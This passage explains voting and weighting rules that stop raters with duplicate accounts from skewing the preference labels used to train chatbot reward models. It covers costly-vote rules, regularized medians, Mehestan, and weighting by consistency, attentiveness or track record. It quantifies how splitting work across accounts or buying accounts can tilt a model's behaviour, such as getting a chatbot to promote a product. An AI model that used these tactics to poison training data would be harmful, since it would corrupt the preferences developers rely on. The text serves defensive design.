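Training doesn't require a label for every item, so a developer can discard disputed items instead of flipping a coin. Discarding them is still false-name-proof for each item, provided that a person who favors the short answer would rather have no label than a label for the long answer. This rule is also neutral and deterministic. The impossibility result doesn't apply because "no label" is a third outcome that favors neither response.

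In the five-rater example, about 99% of the surviving labels would be right. But only 17% of items would survive, so each usable label would require 29 judgments. The reward model would also get no direct training on the questions people disagree about, where weighting matters most.

A developer who does flip coins can still learn which answers raters prefer by combining many items, but the reward model learns a much smaller margin. If 70% of raters prefer short answers and five raters label each item, the unanimity rule picks the short answer for 58% of items. The reward model then learns a score difference of 0.33, compared with 0.85 from single labels and 1.64 from majority labels.

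However, the rule is false-name-proof only for each item separately, and extra accounts still give a rater more influence over the overall choice between short and long answers. Suppose three raters label each item and everyone but the hundredth rater is evenly divided. Each vote this rater casts for a short answer raises its chance of winning that item from 50% to 62.5%, so 60 votes add 7.5 labels for short answers on average. If the rater labels 60 items from each of ten accounts, they add about 75.

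To make that choice false-name-proof, the developer would have to treat it as a single vote, asking all 100 raters whether they prefer short answers in general and flipping one coin unless they all agreed. In the running example, the 99 other raters are divided, so the coin would decide. The hundredth rater's accounts would have no effect on the result, but neither would anyone else's vote.

The unanimity rule also gives a person's first account too much influence. False-name-proofness doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that a second account adds nothing to that influence. If 99 raters prefer the short answer and one prefers the long one, that one vote reduces the short answer's chance from 100% to 50%. On a panel of five, someone who knows which response is better and always votes for the other reduces the label's accuracy from 58% to just under 50%. Under majority vote, the same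 person would reduce it from 84% to 65%.

### When extra accounts cost something

These results assume that extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer asked what is possible when they cost money. In their model, each person gets one free vote and pays c for each additional vote. They measure c as a share of what the outcome is worth to the person. If someone would pay $100 to turn a certain loss for their favorite into a certain win, and a second vote costs $15, then c is 0.15.

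A second vote is worth buying only if it raises the favorite's chance of winning by more than c. Majority rule fails this test when c is below 0.5, because one vote can turn a tie into a certain win, a gain of 50 percentage points. The solution is to make the chance rise gradually. If A has at least as many votes as B and both have at least one, the best rule chooses A with probability

min(1, 1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B))

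If only one option has votes, it wins. The table gives A's chance of winning when c = 0.15.

| Votes for B | 0 for A | 1 for A | 2 for A | 3 for A | 4 for A | 5 for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
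| 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

Each vote for A after the first raises A's chance of winning by at most 15 percentage points. The first vote is free, so it can have a larger effect. For example, when B has three votes, A's first vote raises its chance from 0% to 20%.

Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other neutral rule that satisfies participation and false-name-proofness comes closer to majority rule for any combination of votes. Their proof starts from a tie, where neutrality gives each option a 50% chance of winning. Each vote added to an option's lead can raise that chance by at most c, and their rule always adds the full c until the chance reaches 100%.

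With five raters who are each right 70% of the time, this rule is right 76% of the time when c = 0.15. That is much closer to majority vote (84%) than to the unanimity rule (58%). Its accuracy drops to 64% when c = 0.05 and to 59% when c = 0.01.

More raters help again under this rule. With 101 raters and c = 0.01, the accuracy is about 90%. The rule uses chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), which is 50 votes here, and larger groups tend to produce larger leads. If 1,000 people vote and each favors A with probability 55%, the average lead is 100, and it falls below 50 only about 6% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer prove that as the number of voters grows, the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 100%.

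They also found the best rule for three options, assuming that every option has at least one vote and that people care only about whether their favorite wins. For four or more options, they give an upper limit on how often the leading option can win and a way to search for good rules by computer.

### Bulk discounts and shared costs

Accounts may become cheaper after the first few, for instance because a seller gives discounts or the buyer has learned to pass the checks. Wagman and Conitzer extend their analysis to such cases in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (2014). Let C(t) be the total cost of t accounts, as a share of what the outcome is worth, with C(1) = 0. If each additional account costs at least as much as the one before, the earlier rule still applies, with c equal to the cost of the second account.

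If each additional account costs less than the one before, the leading option wins with probability

1/2 + C(votes for A) − C(votes for B)

as long as A would not already be certain to win with the same votes against a single vote for B. Suppose the second account costs 0.1 and each one after that costs half as much as the last. Any number of accounts then costs less than 0.2 in total. A lead of five votes to one gives A a 69% chance, but a lead of 100 to ten gives it only a 50.04% chance. Although A has ten times as many votes, the rule has to allow for one person having bought 90 of them for almost nothing.

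People who want the same outcome can also share the cost of extra votes. Suppose two people prefer A, two prefer B, and each extra vote costs c = 0.15. If A's supporters each buy one, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 30 points at a cost of 15.

When k people have voted for A, they can split the price of another vote k ways, so a rule that resists such groups can't let that vote add more than c/k. Wagman and Conitzer show that the best rule with this property gives A, when it leads and B has at least one vote, a probability of

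1/2 + c × (1/b + 1/(b + 1) + … + 1/(a − 1))

up to a maximum of 1, where a and b are the votes for A and B. With c = 0.15, a lead of five votes to one now gives A an 81% chance, whereas it won for certain under the earlier rule.

When there are many voters, the sum in brackets is close to log(a/b). A's chance then depends only on the ratio of the votes, so doubling the number of voters on both sides no longer raises it. With c = 0.1, an option with two thirds of the votes wins about 57% of the time and one with 90% wins 72% of the time. To win for certain, an option would need about 148 times as many votes as its rival.

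Wagman and Conitzer prove that if c = 0.1 and true support for A is between one third and two thirds, this rule chooses against the majority at least 40% of the time as the number of voters grows. With c = 0.01, the figure is 49%. The result assumes that groups can make binding agreements to share the cost. That may be unrealistic for strangers on an annotation platform, but not for a company that pays its employees to open accounts.

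### Estimating c for a pool of raters

To use a rule of this kind, a developer needs an estimate of

c = (net cost of one more account) / (value of the outcome to the person)

The cost of an extra account includes its price or the time it takes to open one, unpaid training tasks, labeling work, and the earnings the worker stands to lose if the platform catches them. The developer then has to subtract what the extra account earns. The worker in the earlier example gains $100 from a $70 account, so their net cost is below zero and doesn't deter them from also using the account to vote.

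In their 2014 paper, Wagman and Conitzer suggest encouraging people to vote by offering a reward that is worth having only once, such as a coupon that nobody can use twice. Wages are different because a second payment is worth as much as the first.

The estimate also has to hold for everyone. Wagman and Conitzer show that costs may differ between people, provided that c is no higher than the lowest cost. The developer therefore can't use an average price and has to consider the person with the cheapest access to accounts and the most to gain. If that person can borrow a relative's account for free, c is zero and only the unanimity rule remains.

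Suppose, more optimistically, that every extra account has a net cost of $70. Majority rule is false-name-proof when c is at least 0.5, which here means the outcome is worth at most $140 to anyone. That is plausible for a single label about which of two recipes is clearer, so a developer could safely decide such items by majority if each stood alone.

A model's general behavior can be worth far more. If a company would gain $1 million from having a chatbot recommend its product, c is 0.00007. An option would then need to lead by more than 7,000 votes to be certain of winning. If all but one of Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators voted against recommending the product, recommending it would still win about 25% of the time.

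Dividing the decision among many items doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the same $1 million depends equally on 2,000 items, so each is worth $500. A $70 account that labels 60 of them costs $1.17 per item, which gives a c of 0.0023. With three raters per item, a response that wins by two votes to one would have a 50.2% chance of becoming the label.

These figures are so extreme partly because false-name-proofness must hold whatever the other voters do, including when they are exactly tied. Wagman and Conitzer mention a weaker standard, under which extra votes only have to be unprofitable on average, given what a person expects others to do. Among 3,603 evenly divided voters, one more vote under majority rule raises its side's chance of winning by about 0.7 percentage points on average. By that standard, a $70 account is worth buying only if the outcome is worth more than about $10,500.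 That threshold is 75 times the strict limit, but still far below $1 million.

A developer can also keep majority rule and check some voters' identities. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method that works even if all of a person's accounts look genuine. If the vote is 70 to 30, the developer asks 31 of the 70 winning accounts for identification. A person can verify only one account, because using the same documents twice would expose them. The developer removes any of the 31 that go unverified and starts again with the remaining votes. When this finishes, the winner has more verified supporters than the loser has votes, so nobody gains from extra accounts.

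This saves a lot of checking in a single lopsided election, but less in annotation, where each rater votes on many items. With three labels per item, a two-to-one vote requires checks on both raters in the majority. Almost every active account would eventually be in such a majority, so the developer would end up checking nearly everyone.

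## Limiting or earning each account's influence

A developer who can't make extra accounts worthless can still limit what each one adds. Wagman and Conitzer's rule for costly votes does this in a single election, where each extra vote can raise an option's chance of winning only slightly. Allouah and colleagues limit the change in a score instead. They call a voting method L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one account, whatever it reported, changes each output score by no more than L. Since a developer could remove accounts one at a time, F accounts can move a score by at most

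F × L

If L is 0.01, moving a score by one point takes at least 100 accounts, or $7,000 at $70 each.

This guarantee limits the gain from extra accounts but doesn't remove it, since six accounts may still have six times the effect of one. Allouah and colleagues extend the guarantee to accounts with different weights. A person whose accounts have a total weight of W can move a score by at most L × W. If weight is proportional to work, splitting the same work across more accounts doesn't change this limit.

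### A median with an anchor

Neither the mean nor the median is Lipschitz resilient. If scores have no upper limit, one extreme report can move a mean any distance, and adding one account can shift a median sharply when raters are polarized. Both methods are weakest on items with few raters, and if no honest person has scored an item, the first false account sets its score.

Allouah and colleagues' alternative is the quadratically regularized median. For an item with scores x₁, x₂ and so on, it is the number z that minimizes

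z²/(2L) + Σ |z − xᵢ|

The sum on its own would give the ordinary median. The first term anchors the result at a default score of zero. Each account pulls z toward its own score with a force of one, and the anchor pulls it back with a force of z/L. Unless z lands exactly on somebody's score, the forces balance when

z / L = (accounts scoring above z) − (accounts scoring below z)

Adding one account changes the right-hand side by one, so it moves z by at most L. If n raters all give the same positive score s, the result is the smaller of s and n × L.

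The table compares the three methods on one item. Honest raters give it a 1 and false accounts give it a 10.

| Honest raters | False accounts | Mean | Median | Regularized median, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.1 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 4 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 45 | 6.4 | 10 | 1.5 |

This protection also limits the influence of honest raters. In the second row, three honest raters agree completely, but the item gets less than a third of the score they gave it. Ten such raters would be needed to raise its score to 1.

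### How Mehestan rescales raters

Normalizing each rater's scores in isolation can fail to recover even preferences that everyone shares, so Mehestan also compares raters with one another. It has four steps:

1. Rescale each account's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of raters who gave different scores to the same two items, compare the sizes of the gaps. Each comparison counts as one rater's vote on how far to stretch the other's scale. Average the votes.
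3. Decide in the same way how far to shift each rater's scores up or down.
4. Take the regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item.

Suppose four items are truly worth −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the raters score the first three items as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Step 1 turns the first group's scores into 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's into 0, 2/3 and 1. Averaging each item's scores at this point would give 0, 1/6, 5/6 and 1, which makes the middle gap four times as large as the outer ones when it should be only twice as large.

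Both groups scored the second and third items, and both now place them 2/3 apart, so neither scale needs stretching. But the first group's scores for these items are 1/3 higher than the second group's. Mehestan lowers all the first group's scores by 1/6 and raises all the second group's by 1/6. The two groups' scores for the shared items then match, and the four items score −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, which are spaced in the right proportions.

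A malicious account could distort other people's scores through steps 2 and 3, so both steps use a protected average. The algorithm finds a regularized median with a limit of L/4, moves any value more than L × N/4 from it to the edge of that range, where N is the number of values, and averages the results. One account can shift this average by up to L/2 directly, L/4 by moving the median and L/4 by changing the width of the range, for a total of L. As more raters take part, the range widens until it no longer affects honest values. If those values all lie between −1 and 1 and L is 0.1, 80 raters are enough. Mehestan runs each of its protected steps with a limit of L/7, and the proof shows that this keeps their combined effect within L.

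### What the guarantee costs

Allouah and colleagues included attackers in some of their simulations of 150 voters and 300 items. In those simulations, each honest voter scored about 8% of the items, while the malicious voters scored every item and all submitted the same set of random scores. If a tenth of the voters were malicious, an average item would have about 11 honest scores and 15 malicious ones.

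Mehestan recovered the true preferences better with L = 0.1 than with no limit. The unlimited version performed poorly because attackers could distort everyone's scale. Without attackers, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly. But when scores were very sparse, a plain median of min-max scores did better than Mehestan, because too few raters had scored the same items. The simulated attackers did not choose targets, so the simulations provide little evidence about more careful attacks, although the F × L limit also covers those.

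The proof that Mehestan recovers shared preferences requires a minimum number of raters per item:

(8/L) × (largest gap between items / smallest gap between items)²

The smallest gap excludes ties. In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so the formula gives 1,280 raters per item at L = 0.1 and 12,800 at L = 0.01. In the simulations, far fewer can be enough for a good approximation, but halving each account's possible influence still doubles the number of raters the proof requires.

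Preference data rarely have that many raters per item. If only one person rates an item, Mehestan can move its score at most L/7 from the default, or 0.014 at L = 0.1, whether the rater thought it good or superb. The method is better suited to a short list of items that many people score, such as models on a leaderboard or proposed rules for a chatbot's behavior.

The choice of L also depends on what happens to the scores afterward. At its optimum, the last step of RLHF multiplies a response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). If the developer uses the protected scores as rewards, F accounts can raise one response by F × L and lower another by the same amount, which changes the odds between them by a factor of up to

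e^(2FL/β)

With L = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is 1.2 for one account and 7.4 for ten.

Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can recover every preference held by a majority of sufficiently active voters. A close vote shows why this is plausible. If 1,001 people rank two items one way and 1,000 rank them the other way, removing two people can change the majority. If a method always followed the majority and separated the items by a visible amount, its scores would have to jump. The regularized median moves gradually, so a narrow majority has only a small effect on the score.

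### Weights from consistency

Other methods weight accounts by their past behavior. A developer might trust raters who judge similar items similarly. Ghafouri and colleagues counted an inconsistency whenever an annotator's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the median annotator was inconsistent on 36.7% of the pairs they had rated. Some inconsistent answers don't reflect an opinion worth keeping. For example, one person in PRISM scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

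But filtering can also change whose opinions count. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as more harmful, so removing inconsistent annotators reversed nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts. Part of the difference may come from people who rate nearly everything as very harmful, since they can hardly contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

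Consistency is also weak evidence that an account isn't one of several run by the same person. Someone who always chooses the shorter answer is perfectly consistent in every account. An erratic rater can hide inconsistencies by splitting ratings across accounts, because the developer can compare ratings only within an account. Sixty ratings in one account give the developer 1,770 pairs to compare, while six accounts of ten ratings give 270.

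### Weights from attentiveness

A chatbot company can also collect comparisons from its users, some of whom will click without reading. To find the careful ones, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, generate the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If people in general prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, user j chooses it with probability

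1/2 + ηⱼ × (μ − 1/2)

where ηⱼ is the user's attentiveness. It is 1 for someone who reads carefully and 0 for someone who picks at random. An expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. The developer can then keep only users who are, say, 95% likely to exceed a chosen level.

This threshold favors people who use a single account. Suppose half of all users are fully attentive, half pick at random, and μ is 0.74, as for one pair of models in the study. An account with 60 labels passes if it chose the stronger model at least 41 times, which an attentive user does 87% of the time. An account with ten labels passes only if it chose the stronger model all ten times, which an attentive user does 5% of the time. A careful person who splits 60 labels across six accounts will probably lose most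 of those labels.

Splitting labels across accounts also hurts someone who knows which model is stronger and wants to promote particular responses from the weaker one. That person can cast 19 such votes from one account of 60 labels and still pass. The total falls to 16 with two accounts of 30, 12 with three accounts of 20, and none with six accounts of ten, because each account needs its own ordinary votes before it can cast any of these.

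Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. They kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. In four tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its original version by one to six percentage points. When the two responses came from the same model (μ = 0.5), the filter could not separate attentive users from inattentive ones, and the win rate stayed at 59%.

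The simulated users either followed one reward model or flipped a coin, so none of them had unusual tastes. A real person might read carefully and prefer the weaker model's responses because they are shorter. If that person chose the stronger model 45% of the time, the formula would treat them as completely inattentive. Cai and Li suggest clustering users or accounting for the prompts when users ask about different things. This might also help when users have different tastes.

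### Weights from past accuracy

When questions have right answers, a platform can check each rater's record. In a method by Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each labeler reports how likely it is that one response is better than the other. The platform later learns which was better and updates the labeler's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

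A labeler minimizes their expected squared error by reporting honestly. If they believe the chance is 70%, their expected error is 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Hao and Duan set α to (2/3) × √(2 log N / T) for N labelers and T rounds, which is about 0.2 for 100 labelers and 100 rounds. After 100 rounds with this α, a labeler with an average error of 0.1 has 23 times the weight of one who always reported 50%.

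Hao and Duan prove that the platform's total error exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most

3 × √(T × log N / 2)

The average excess per round therefore shrinks slowly toward zero. With 100 accounts, the bound is 0.46 per round after 100 rounds, which is worse than the error of 0.25 from always guessing 50%. It falls below 0.05 after 10,000 rounds. Extra accounts have little effect on the bound, because it depends on the number of accounts only through the logarithm. Going from 100 accounts to 10,000 raises the bound by 41%.

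The method still rewards extra accounts. Every account starts with a weight of 1, and weights only fall, so ten accounts with identical reports always have ten times the weight of one. Anyone could also gain influence by replacing an old account with a new one. After 100 rounds, the labeler with an average error of 0.1 has a weight of 0.13, so a new account with a weight of 1 would count almost eight times as much.

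The later version of the method, in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), considers a newcomer who starts with less weight than an established worker. If the newcomer is more accurate, they catch up within

log(established weight / newcomer's weight) / (α × difference in average error)

rounds, rounded up. A newcomer with a tenth of the weight and an average error of 0.1 instead of 0.25 would need about 76 rounds. If rounds are weekly, that is almost a year and a half.

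All of this depends on learning the right answer. The 2024 paper assumes that customers' experience reveals the better response. The 2026 paper focuses on questions such as whether a road is congested, which California's nearly 40,000 road sensors can settle later. Most questions about a chatbot's tone or politics have no such check. Some crowdsourcing platforms use EM to estimate the right answers from agreement among workers, but Hao and Duan prove that workers can then gain weight by siding with the majority. A person with several accounts can also create a majority, and EM will then treat the accounts' agreement as evidence that each one is reliable.

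### When a record stops protecting

A developer can make new accounts less useful by starting their weights near zero and raising them as they build a record. Suppose an account with m satisfactory comparisons has weight

w(m) = m² / (m² + 60²)

The weight grows almost as the square of m at first, reaches 1/2 at 60 comparisons, and then levels off near 1. The table shows a person's total weight if they keep all their work in one account or split it across several.

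| Total comparisons | One account | Accounts of 10 | Accounts of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 1.62 | 5.00 |
| 6,000 | 1.00 | 16.2 | 50.0 |

Someone with 60 comparisons gets the most weight by using one account. Dividing the work equally between two accounts starts to increase total weight at about 85 comparisons. The best size for an account is 60 comparisons, so a person with 600 can divide them among ten accounts and multiply their weight by five.

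Under any rule that limits an account's weight to some maximum, the weight per comparison, w(m)/m, eventually falls toward zero as m grows, so a person with enough work gains by splitting it across accounts. The developer can delay this by making the weight level off at a larger m, but people with little work then count for less. Squared weight avoids the problem because it never levels off, but it rewards people for sharing an account.

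The record also has to measure work and not just age. If an account gained weight just by existing for six months, a person could open ten on the same day and wait. A record also makes an account worth more to a buyer. In the market AlgorithmWatch investigated, a new owner could take over the weight someone else had earned.

This protection also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. Under the formula above, an annotator with 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, has a weight of 0.09, while one with 500 has a weight of 0.99, eleven times as much. If a project wants many people to contribute a little each, the formula would remove most of their influence.

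People with minority views may never earn full weight if a rater's record measures agreement with other raters. Suppose 80 raters prefer short answers, 20 prefer long ones, and the platform counts the majority's choice as correct. Under Hao and Duan's rule with α = 0.2, if everyone reports their own taste with certainty, the minority's share of the weight falls from 20% to 2.6% in ten rounds. Its members could keep their weight by reporting what they expect the majority to choose, but then the data would no longer contain their preferences.

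### Tolerating duplicates

Some developers may accept that duplicate accounts exist and ask how far to trust the result. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) studies votes between two options in which each person has a random number of identities. Measures such as CAPTCHAs, which are meant to stop automated sign-ups, can change how those numbers are distributed. The paper gives a criterion for comparing the distributions and a statistical test for judging an election's outcome.

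A rough calculation shows what matters. Suppose a people favor A, b people favor B, and everyone's number of accounts comes from the same distribution. In a large election, the chance that the more popular option wins depends on

(average accounts per person / standard deviation) × (a − b) / √(a + b)

The larger this number, the more likely the result is to be right. A high average number of accounts per person does no harm in itself. If everyone had exactly two accounts, for example, the standard deviation would be zero and the more popular option would always win.

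In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 520 favor A. If half of the people have one account and half have two, A wins more than 99.9% of the time. If 95% have one account and 5% have eleven, A wins only 81% of the time, although the average is 1.5 accounts per person in both cases. A check that stopped all duplicates but also drove away half of the voters at random would raise that 81% to 90%.

A developer can use the same reasoning to test whether a lead reflects a real preference. Suppose A gets 780 votes and B gets 720. If people were evenly divided, A would lead by at least 60 votes less than 0.01% of the time in the first pool, but 19% of the time in the second. The result is convincing only if the developer knows that few people hold many accounts.

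By Kish's formula, 1,500 equally weighted rater accounts represent the population as well as 900 equally weighted people would in the first pool, but only as well as 321 would in the second. A developer who calculates the margin of error from 1,500 accounts will therefore underestimate it in both cases.

To estimate the distribution, a developer could check the owners of a random sample of accounts. The developer would have to correct for the sample containing too many people with several accounts, since each account gives its owner another chance of being sampled. In the second pool, for example, people with eleven accounts are 5% of the population but own 37% of the accounts.

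These calculations assume that the number of accounts a person holds is unrelated to the option they favor. That assumption is reasonable for workers who open accounts to earn more, but not for a company promoting its product. If the 520 people who favor A average 1.5 accounts and the 480 who favor B average 1.7, B wins by about 816 votes to 780, even though more people favor A. A larger election with the same proportions and averages would make this wrong result more certain.
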